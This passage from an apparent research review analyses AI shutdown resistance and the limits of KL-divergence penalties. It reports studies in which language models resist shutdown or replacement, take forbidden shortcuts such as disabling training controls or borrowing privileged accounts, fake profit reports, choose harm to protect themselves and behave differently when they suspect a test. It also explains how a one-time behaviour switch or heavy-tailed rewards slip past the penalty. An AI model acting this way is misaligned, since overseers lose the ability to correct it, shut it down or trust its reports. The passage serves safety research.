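The argument applies only if the randomness is a mistake from the agent's point of view. An agent that values entropy already has its preferred mix of reward and randomness, so becoming more precise would make it worse off. An agent whose goals change at random has no errors to correct, though each goal might give it a reason to stop later goals from replacing that one.

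### How far the penalty protects

A penalty for moving away from the reference model limits interference for a given reward and coefficient, because it holds the model close to one that rarely interferes. But developers sometimes stop partway, make the current model the new reference, and carry on training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of this have the same ideal result as one round with the coefficient divided by k. If the original reference interferes 0.01% of the time, interfering has a reward advantage of 5, and the coefficient is 1, the rate of interference would be 1.5% after one round, 69% after two and 99.7% after three. Resetting the reference still improved the models' true reward in the experiments, so developers have a good reason to do it.

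The penalty is also weak against a behaviour that the model has to switch to only once, such as disabling a button. If the reference model disables the button 0.01% of the time, making that action certain adds log(10,000), or about 9.2 nats, to the divergence. Over a response of 1,000 tokens, this averages less than 0.01 nats per token, which looks negligible to anyone monitoring the average.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues observed this in an experiment in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). They trained a model to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The teacher had a fixed divergence budget for the whole conversation. With a budget of 20, the teacher used much of it early to switch to saying nothing, which led the student to say nothing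 either. Staying silent then used little further divergence. With a budget of 10, the teacher did the same less completely. In longer conversations with the same total budgets, the teacher was silent for at least as large a share of the time, although the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total divergence rather than the average per token.

They also prove a more general result. An ideal imitator of people can't be sure how people would behave after an unprecedented event, so it gives some probability to many simple possibilities. A policy that behaves normally until such an event, and then pursues reward by any means, can therefore stay close to the imitator even if no person would act that way. More data reduces this problem, but extremely slowly. The proof concerns an idealized imitator that no one can build, but a model's first real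 shutdown request might be such an event. They propose using a reference policy that asks for help when it is uncertain, though nobody has a practical version.

Errors in the reward can also defeat the penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers heavy-tailed rewards, whose extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. It proves that a model can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence from the reference model, while being no more useful than that model. It does so by occasionally producing outputs with extremely high rewards.

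Suppose a model produces outputs worth at least t with probability 10/t, which raises its average reward by 10. The reference produces such outputs with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case below and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Reward of the rare outputs | How often the model produces them | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
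| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, the model incurs a penalty of about 10 units however it gets the extra reward, but with the heavy tail, the penalty approaches zero as the outputs it uses become rarer and more extreme.

This problem may be uncommon in practice. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found their rewards mostly consistent with light tails. When they searched for token sequences that one of the models overrated, the highest-scoring one they found had a reward of only 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, and was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required 13 units of divergence. They also prove that if errors have light tails and are independent of the true value of a response, weakening the penalty can make the model as useful as one likes. But they doubt that real errors are independent.

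Later papers propose changing the penalty or the reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a related measure that limits how much weight extreme rewards can gain. It proves that, for a broad class of tails, reward cannot grow without limit under a fixed divergence budget. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains the reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses. Language models trained on this reward did not need a penalty, whereas those trained on an ordinary reward did much better with one.

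A simpler solution to heavy tails is to bound the reward, as developers do when they score right answers 1 and wrong answers 0. But the penalty must still be strong enough. If interfering earns 1 and leaving the button alone earns 0, a model whose reference model interferes 0.01% of the time will interfere more than half the time once the penalty coefficient is below about 0.11.

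## Does shutdown behaviour in language models vary smoothly with incentives and temperature?

Researchers have measured how often language models avoid or ignore shutdown in many settings, usually to compare models. Few studies changed a model's incentives in steps and measured this rate at each step. In those that did, some rates changed gradually and others jumped, and the study designs rarely make clear which rule the model was following.

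### A threat raised in steps

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) comes closest to a softmax fit, and it varied the stake. Eight models played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. Choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown or deletion, ranked from 0 (none) to 10. The researchers sampled each model 50 times at each rank. A model that takes 2 points instead of 3 to avoid shutdown is in effect giving up one point for Prevent, although the game had no button to touch.

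They then fitted a curve in which the log-odds of choosing 3 change linearly with the rank. If each rank is equally bad for the model, that is the two-option softmax formula. Four models responded clearly to shutdown, and their fitted curves imply these chances of choosing 3:

| Model | Change in log-odds per rank | Rank 0 | Rank 3 | Rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.29 | 97% | 94% | 66% |
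| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.17 | 97% | 50% | 0.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.70 | 70% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| GPT-4o | −0.40 | 10% | 3% | 0.2% |

GPT-4o behaved differently from the other models. At rank 0, choosing 3 posed no threat to it, yet it mostly avoided 3, so it was probably reacting more to the mention of shutdown than to the size of the threat.

Deletion produced sharper switches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 3 every time up to rank 4 and never from rank 5 upwards, while Claude Opus 4.1 chose it only at rank 0. Mikaelson and colleagues read the deletion rank as a probability, so that rank 5 means 50%. On that reading, an exact maximizer would switch where Sonnet did if it valued avoiding deletion at 2 to 2.5 points, and where Opus did if it valued avoiding deletion at more than 10. A very precise softmax agent would look the same, because its S-curve could fit entirely between two neighbouring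 ranks.

Mikaelson and colleagues also classified the shape of each response. Of 48 combinations of model and penalty, they found one gradual trade-off and four sharp thresholds, and they labelled 22 "unstable". That label is weaker evidence against softmax than it seems. To count as gradual, the eleven rates had to fall (or rise) without any reversal. A perfect softmax agent with the slope of GPT-5's fitted curve would almost always fail this test, because the rate on that curve drops by only 1 to 6 percentage points from one rank to the next, while the standard error of each difference, with 50 samples per rank, is 4 to 9 points.

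The same data could support a better test. The researchers counted choices of options 1 and 2 together. Counting them separately would show whether the odds of choosing 2 over 1 stay the same at every rank, however bad option 3 becomes, as softmax requires (Luce's condition). Those odds would also give the precision per point, and the slope would then show how many points each rank is worth to the model.

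In a follow-up, the researchers told the models that this was the final round, which removed any reason to stay on to collect more points. The results did not match what a model simply planning for points would do.

### When self-preservation costs the company more

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) varied something closer to the cost. In each of 1,000 scenarios, a company must decide whether to replace its AI system with a candidate that scores up to 5 percentage points higher on average across several benchmarks. The model under test answers once as the deployed system and once as the candidate. Its self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which it favours the system it is playing both times.

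Most of the 23 models had a rate above 40%, with a low of 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a high of 77.7% for the non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast. The rate fell as the candidate's lead grew, so models favoured themselves less when doing so sacrificed more performance. When the lead was small, models in the deployed role often cited switching costs that the scenario had never mentioned, but the same models dismissed those costs when in the candidate role.

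A self-preservation rate above zero doesn't by itself show a preference. Let p be the chance that the model keeps itself as the deployed system and q the chance that it picks itself as the candidate. If its two answers are independent, it favours itself twice with probability pq and votes against itself twice with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The difference, p + q − 1, measures the directed tendency. A model that tossed a coin each time would have a self-preservation rate of 25% and no directed tendency. Phi-4 scored 27.5% and Llama-3.3-70B scored 28.5%, only slightly higher, but models very rarely voted against themselves in both roles, whereas a coin-tossing model would do so 25% of the time.

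The gradual decline is also weak evidence of softmax. Migliarini and colleagues built their scenarios from 23 system prompts, 29 user prompts and 55 ways of asking for a decision. Suppose each wording gives the model a different threshold, below which it always chooses to keep itself and above which it never does. If the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 4 points, the average rate falls in a straight line even though the model never chooses randomly. Only repeated samples of the same prompt, with results reported separately for each prompt, can distinguish this explanation from softmax.

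### Making interference useful or necessary

Influence mattered more than stakes in *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026). The study gave ten models seven computing tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. Some shortcuts involved shutdown, such as disabling the controls that would end a training run, while others involved moving money or borrowing a privileged account. The researchers changed one condition at a time and ran each combination of model, task and condition three times. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of the 1,680 runs.

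| Change | Quantity varied | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling the task critical | Stake | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Blocking the official route | Need for the shortcut | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| Making the rules vague | Instructions | 1.9% | 6.7% |
| Permitting the shortcut | Instructions | 1.9% | 8.1% |
| Making a permitted shortcut useless | Influence on the task | 8.1% | 0.5% |

The models took a permitted shortcut far more often when it helped, as any incentive-driven agent would. The null result for stakes is less informative because the 1.9% rate is only four runs out of 210. If higher stakes had doubled that to eight, the difference would have been hard to tell from chance. Calling a task critical may also do little to change what the model stands to gain, whereas blocking a route removes its only honest way to succeed.

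Two Gemini models took the shortcut in 17% of their runs and the other eight models did in 2%, so the pooled average of 5.1% describes neither group.

In a small experiment in *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) put four models in charge of a company's accounts and told them that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal, so the threat grew with each loss-making year. Each model did the job five times, for 20 runs in total. No reports were false in the two profitable years. In the three loss-making years that followed, the models reported fake profits in 7, 10 and then 14 runs. The rising rate fits a growing incentive, but the years always came in the same order, and a model that had faked one report may have faked the next to stay consistent. The prompt also gave no probability of dismissal, so the rate can't be plotted against one.

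### Instructions can move the rate further

Lu and colleagues also wrote 1,000 scenarios in which an AI system can either accept a choice that may lead to its shutdown or protect itself by harming others. They tested three small models with and without an extra paragraph at the end of the prompt. One stressed the model's task, another its value to society and a third long-term benefits. The models chose the harmful option at these rates:

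| Extra paragraph | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Task | 46.4% | 9.9% | 14.1% |
| Value to society | 14.6% | 7.4% | 10.5% |
| Long-term benefits | 17.5% | 6.2% | 7.8% |

The task paragraph multiplied Qwen's odds of choosing harm by about 10 and the other two models' odds by about 2.5. Either a higher stake or simple instruction-following could explain this, because the paragraphs also work as instructions. The task version calls the mission the most important thing, and the long-term version tells the model to put long-term benefits first even if someone has to lose out.

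The format of the question had an even larger effect. In their main test, Lu and colleagues asked each model for a "superficial" thought to show to users and a hidden "inner" thought that guides its real actions. GPT-5-Chat chose harm in 0.9% of its superficial thoughts and 92.7% of its inner ones, though the scenario and any stakes in it were the same for both. Lu and colleagues treat the inner thoughts as a first attempt at exposing hidden reasoning, and acknowledge that there is no agreed way to find out what a model really thinks. Asking for a secret thought may well have led the model to write a sinister one.

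*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) mainly varied the shutdown request and its timing. It inserted requests into recorded sessions of AI agents at work and checked whether the model stopped. The study ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using six wordings and ten positions in each session. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. These tests measure compliance but not interference, so a model that talked its operator out of ever sending a request would get a perfect score.

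Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (real developers' sessions). On SWE-chat, the rate was 2.7% after a plain request to stop and 0.3% after a message that the task had been cancelled. The lower rate after cancellation is consistent with a task-driven agent, since there is nothing left to finish, but also with an obedient one.

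The rates did not vary consistently with the shutdown request's position in the session. On SWE-bench they rose from 0.3% at the start to 1.2% at the end, on Terminal-Bench they peaked at 4.5% in the middle, and on SWE-chat they stayed between 1.2% and 1.5%. Position could serve as a rough measure of stake, since an agent near the end has little left to do before it completes its task, but position also changes other things. On Terminal-Bench, for example, models treated early requests as more suspicious than late ones.

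### Reading the odds from the scores

Researchers don't need to sample one-token answers from an open model, because the difference between the scores of two answers is their log-odds at a temperature of 1. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) used this difference for a very small model choosing between KEEP, which leaves a process running, and STOP, which accepts its shutdown. The aim was to find a direction inside the network along which to push the model towards STOP, and the study didn't vary incentives.

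Before any push, the model preferred STOP in 76 of 192 held-out cases, made up of 96 scenarios, each shown with the two answers in both orders. The push changed the answer in four cases across the validation and held-out sets. In all four, the model had already preferred STOP when the same answers appeared in the opposite order, so its original choice depended on which option carried which label.

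Researchers can remove such a bias by testing both orders, if the bias adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Suppose the log-odds of KEEP are 1.5 when it comes first and −0.5 when it comes second. Their average, 0.5, is the preference for KEEP, and the bias towards whichever option comes first is 1.0. A researcher who tested only one order would measure a KEEP rate of 82% or 38%, when the underlying preference corresponds to 62%.

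The results also give little sign that the model was protecting itself. Davaripour trained a detector to recognize shutdown scenarios and reports the model's initial preference in the scenarios it detected. In the held-out set, the model preferred KEEP in 33 of 68 such cases when it was the process facing shutdown, and in 51 of 76 when another process was.

### Has anyone varied the temperature?

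Most of these studies held the sampling temperature fixed or left it to the provider. Lu and colleagues used 0.6 for their 1,000 scenarios, Biyani and colleagues requested 1.0 on two of their three datasets, and Migliarini and colleagues used each model's recommended setting. No published experiment seems to have measured interference across a range of temperatures, or across a range of stated chances of shutdown at an actual off-switch. The deletion prompts in *Beyond Mimicry* come closest to the second kind of experiment.

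The closest evidence is the small check described earlier, in which Cullen and colleagues raised an untrained Qwen model's temperature to 1.6 and its rates hardly changed. If a model chooses in a single token and takes one option 90% of the time at a temperature of 1, that rate should drop to 80% at 1.6. So either Qwen's rates started near 0%, 50% or 100%, where temperature has little effect, or something other than the last token settled the decision.

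Their models did respond to the size of the expected gain, but two sizes are too few to draw a curve.

### Resistance or confusion?

A model's rate of shutdown resistance means little unless we know how the model interpreted its task. In one well-known study, models learned partway through a set of maths problems that they were about to be shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that rates of resistance in this study differed widely between models and instructions.

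Thorstad gives several reasons not to see these rates as strong evidence of resistance. The experimenters told the models to complete a task, and the models had no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. No serious harm was at stake. The rates come from one study of one task, and most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one model.

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a Google DeepMind investigation by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same set-up. The model was trying to finish what it took to be its main goal. When told plainly that complying with shutdown came first, it stopped resisting. According to Thorstad, telling three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, or why people wanted it, had the same effect.

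The opposing view accepts most of these facts but draws a different conclusion. An agent that blocks its off-switch to finish a task is doing what the shutdown theorems predict. The theorems require only that the task goes better if the agent keeps running, not that the agent values its own survival. In these tests, the instructions supply the task, so a clearer instruction can remove the incentive as well as the confusion. That wouldn't help if a model had acquired its goal in training and nobody could rewrite it in the prompt.

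The newer studies contain evidence for both sides. Among the SWE-chat responses that Biyani and colleagues counted as non-compliant, 18.5% of those with a classified reason agreed to stop but used the command for postponing shutdown, which looks like a mistake. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason for non-compliance was that the request seemed suspicious. Without the signature check, Qwen 3.8 27B's non-compliance rate there rose from 11.7% to 47.5%, and Claude Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%. Doubting an unsigned message is reasonable, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored real requests, also stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones planted in files it was reading.

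60.8% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. *Instrumental Choices* reports 83 confirmed cases of a model taking a shortcut to complete its task, and in 69 of them the model had already opened the relevant rules. Blocking the official route while the ban was clear also raised the rate more than making the rules vague while the route was open. When Migliarini and colleagues told the Instruct version of Qwen3-30B to accept replacement, its self-preservation rate fell from 76.6% but was still 32.1%.

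Confusion probably accounts for much of the highest rates, but it doesn't explain why models take a shortcut more often when it is useful. If the problem is confusion, clear instructions should make the rate low and insensitive to incentives. If incentives are at work, the rate should still vary with them, although this may be hard to see when the rate is close to zero.

### Models that recognize the test

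OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests reveal about how the model's behaviour generalizes. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in use.

There is little direct evidence on shutdown. Adding "This is an evaluation" to the prompt lowered the self-preservation rate of the Thinking version of Qwen3-30B from 33.2% to 19.7%, but that model's baseline rate had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs. The Instruct version's rate hardly changed. *Instrumental Choices* searched the models' visible text and found clear suspicion of a test in 11 of 1,680 runs, though a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

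Using recorded sessions may make shutdown tests look less like tests. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to judge how likely each transcript was to be a test. SWE-chat sessions scored an average of 0.43 before the shutdown request and 0.79 after it, about the same as the judges gave to transcripts of real use. Both benchmarks scored above 0.9 even before the request.

If a model can tell it is being tested, that could distort the shape of the curve relating interference to incentive, as well as its height. If the model becomes suspicious mainly when the stakes look dramatic, its measured rate of interference could level off or fall where its incentive to interfere is strongest.

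### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would vary the stake, influence, cost and temperature independently, using a shutdown mechanism inside the working environment, as Biyani and colleagues recommend for future work. Suppose an agent earns points for a task and there is a 90% chance that it will be shut down halfway. It can leave the mechanism alone or run a script that lowers this chance. The researchers would choose:

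- the points it can still earn after the halfway mark: 0, 2.5, 10 or 40
- how far the script lowers the chance of shutdown: by 5, 20, 40 or 80 percentage points
- the points it loses by running the script, whether or not it is then shut down: 0, 1 or 2
- the sampling temperature: 0.5, 1 or 1.5

That makes 144 combinations. The experiment needs 200 answers to each with a clear ban on the script and another 200 with clear permission, for a total of 57,600, slightly fewer than *ShutdownMod* collected.

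The table shows how often four kinds of agent would run the script at a temperature of 1. The softmax agent has a precision of 1 per point. The agent with random goals draws a new stake each time from a normal distribution whose mean is the number of points on offer and whose standard deviation is 80% of the mean. The agent with a preferential gap never gives up points to change how long it runs, and runs the script half the time if doing so loses it no points. The instruction-follower is under the ban.

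| Points at stake | Influence | Cost | Softmax | Random goals | Preferential gap | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 73% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2 | 88% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 38% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 88% | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0 | 62% | 89% | 50% | 0% |

Doubling the influence and the cost together is especially useful because it doubles the softmax agent's log-odds but doesn't change the behaviour of the agent with random goals, which still needs a stake of 5 points to justify the script. With 200 answers per combination, the resulting gap between 88% for the softmax agent and 73% for the agent with random goals is almost four times its standard error. The free script provides the influence test described earlier, and raising the points at stake while the script stays free is an improvement test for a preferential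 gap.

The last two agents in the table behave differently when they are allowed to use the script but running it has a cost. An instruction-follower told to earn as many points as it can runs the script whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost. The agent with a gap still does not run it.

The 200 answers should come from 20 wordings, each sampled 10 times. If a softmax agent's rate is 73% for every wording, all 10 samples agree only about 4% of the time, so about one of the 20 wordings should give unanimous answers. If each wording fixes the answer and the only randomness is in the researchers' choice of prompt, all 20 will give unanimous answers. For an open model that answers in one token, the researchers could read the log-odds directly and detect a slope even when the rate is one in a million.

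Varying the temperature reveals more about where a model makes its decision than about why. If the model decides in a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes an option it chose 73% of the time rise to 88%, whatever the source of the preference, whereas the rate could move either way if the model decides during its reasoning. A low temperature could also make a preferential gap look like a preference. For example, a model that runs a free script 55% of the time at a temperature of 1, perhaps only because of the order of the options, would run it 88% of the time at 0.1.
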